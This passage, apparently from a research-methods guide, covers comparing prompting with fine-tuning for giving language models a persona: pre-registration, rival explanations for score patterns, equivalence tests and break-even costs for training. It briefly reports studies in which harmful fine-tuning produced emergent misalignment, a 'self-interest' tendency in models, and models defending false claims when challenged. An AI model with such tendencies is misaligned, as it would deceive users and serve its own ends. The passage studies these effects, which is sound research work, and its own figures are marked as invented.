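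Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses and the plan of analysis before collecting the data. Vaccaro's template asks for the exact version of each model, the full text of the prompts, the judge's instructions and the rule for refusals. It also asks how many prompts the researcher tried during development. For a comparison of prompting and training, the plan should cover several more decisions:

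- whether the main result is the raw lead or the comparison of each method with its control
- the number of training runs and prompt wordings, and what happens if a run fails
- how to match coherence
- the margin for equivalence
- the challenges for persistence, and which ones the persona should resist

The plan lets readers separate planned tests from later discoveries, and researchers can still explore the data further. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, for instance, set a target in advance for how often their model should obey an instruction to think in English after reinforcement learning. The rate rose by 9.1 points, and they reported this as a real improvement that fell short of the target.

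Using new questions in the main study also helps avoid overestimating an effect. Kaplan first tested seven tendencies in a small preliminary run and chose two that had changed, including self-interest, which had fallen by about 18 points. He then wrote new questions for the main study, where self-interest fell by 12 points. The effect was real, but choosing it for its size had probably made it look larger in the preliminary run.

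### What each pattern supports

A set of scores often has several possible explanations. The last column of this table gives a test that would help decide between the two explanations in the same row.

| Pattern | What it supports | Rival explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength, but the trained trait persists more | Training made the trait harder to remove | "Stop role-playing" cancels an instruction that only the prompted model has | Ask both models for a neutral tone |
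| The neutral-trained model gains as much as the trait-trained one | The training procedure raises the score, whatever the trait | The neutral data contained some of the trait | Score the neutral training answers for the trait |
| Training leads only on questions like those in its data | The trait didn't generalise | The other questions give less occasion for the trait | See whether the prompted model's score also falls on them |
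| Training gives a stronger trait but less coherent answers | Training can push the trait further | The judge rewards damaged or exaggerated answers | Weaken the adapter until coherence matches |
| A trait prompt adds little after training | Both methods have the same effect on the model | The scale has no room left | Repeat the test with a weaker adapter |
| The methods don't differ | They work about equally well | The study is too noisy, or one setting hides a difference | Run an equivalence test, and repeat it in other settings |

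The invented data fit the first pattern. The gap in persistence, 84% against 20%, is too large to be noise, so the remaining doubt is about the challenge. To test it, the researcher can ask both models for a neutral tone. If the trained model's score drops to about 35, it was able to stop being sarcastic all along, but if the score stays near 66, the trait is hard to remove.

An average can also hide the third pattern. If half of the 200 questions resemble the training data, and training leads by 12 points on those and trails by 6 on the others, the overall lead is still 3 points. The standard error for each half is 2.5, so the standard error of the 18-point difference between the halves is about 3.5, and the difference is clearly real. Variation between training runs matters less here than for the overall lead, because a run that happened to produce an unusually sarcastic model would tend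 to raise the trained model's scores on both halves.

A control can sometimes rule out the simplest rival explanation for a difference between two models, which is that one had more training. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compared character training with the harmful training that causes emergent misalignment, and found that harmful training changed the models more deeply. To check whether the amount of training explained the difference, the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same number of examples with the same settings. Harmful training still shifted the models' internal representation of truth by as much or more, and the harmfully trained models defended their claims more often when challenged. But on Qwen, the internal shift was close to zero for both kinds of training at the smaller of the two sample sizes.

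Kaplan's results show that turning reasoning on can hide a difference between models. The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers passed the equivalence test with reasoning on, but was 30 points less aligned than its reference with reasoning off. A comparison of personas on a reasoning model should therefore include both settings. Kaplan also put 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt of the unmodified Qwen. They had no measurable effect on self-interest, while fine-tuning on entirely harmful answers lowered the score by 12 points. This does not clearly show an advantage for training, because the trained model had seen 6,000 examples and Kaplan tested the prompt only with reasoning on.

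### When training pays for itself

If the methods perform about equally well, cost may decide between them. Let $F$ be the full one-off cost of training, including data, computing and staff time. Let $L$ be the length of the prompt in tokens and $p$ the price per input token. Many services offer prompt caching, which charges less for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. If a share $h$ of calls can reuse the stored prompt at a fraction $c$ of the full price, training breaks even after

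$$N = \frac{F}{L\,p\,(1 - h + hc)}$$

calls. The table uses invented prices: \$2,000 for training, \$1 per million input tokens, and a tenth of that for cached tokens. The longest prompt is about the size of the fourteen example conversations that Askell and colleagues used.

| System prompt | No caching | 80% of calls cached | All calls cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, 10 tokens | 200 million calls | 710 million | 2 billion |
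| Constitution, 400 tokens | 5 million | 18 million | 50 million |
| Example conversations, 6,000 tokens | 330,000 | 1.2 million | 3.3 million |

A chat with twenty user messages counts as twenty calls. Caching works only if the start of the prompt stays identical, so a developer who puts the user's name or the time before the constitution will pay the full price on every call. A service may also not cache very short prompts.

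Small differences in other costs can outweigh the saving on prompt tokens. Suppose the fine-tuned model costs \$0.0001 more per call to run, perhaps because it can't share servers as efficiently as the original. With the 400-token constitution, the break-even point rises from 5 million to 6.7 million calls without caching, and from 18 million to about 170 million with 80% of calls cached. If every call is cached, the prompt costs only \$0.00004 per call and training never pays for itself. Longer answers from the fine-tuned model would have the same effect, since 20 extra output tokens at \$5 per million also add \$0.0001 per call.

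The developer may also have to retrain the persona whenever a better base model comes out. If that happens every six months, the constitution would have to be used in about 100,000 calls a day, with 80% of them cached, for training to break even before the next retraining.
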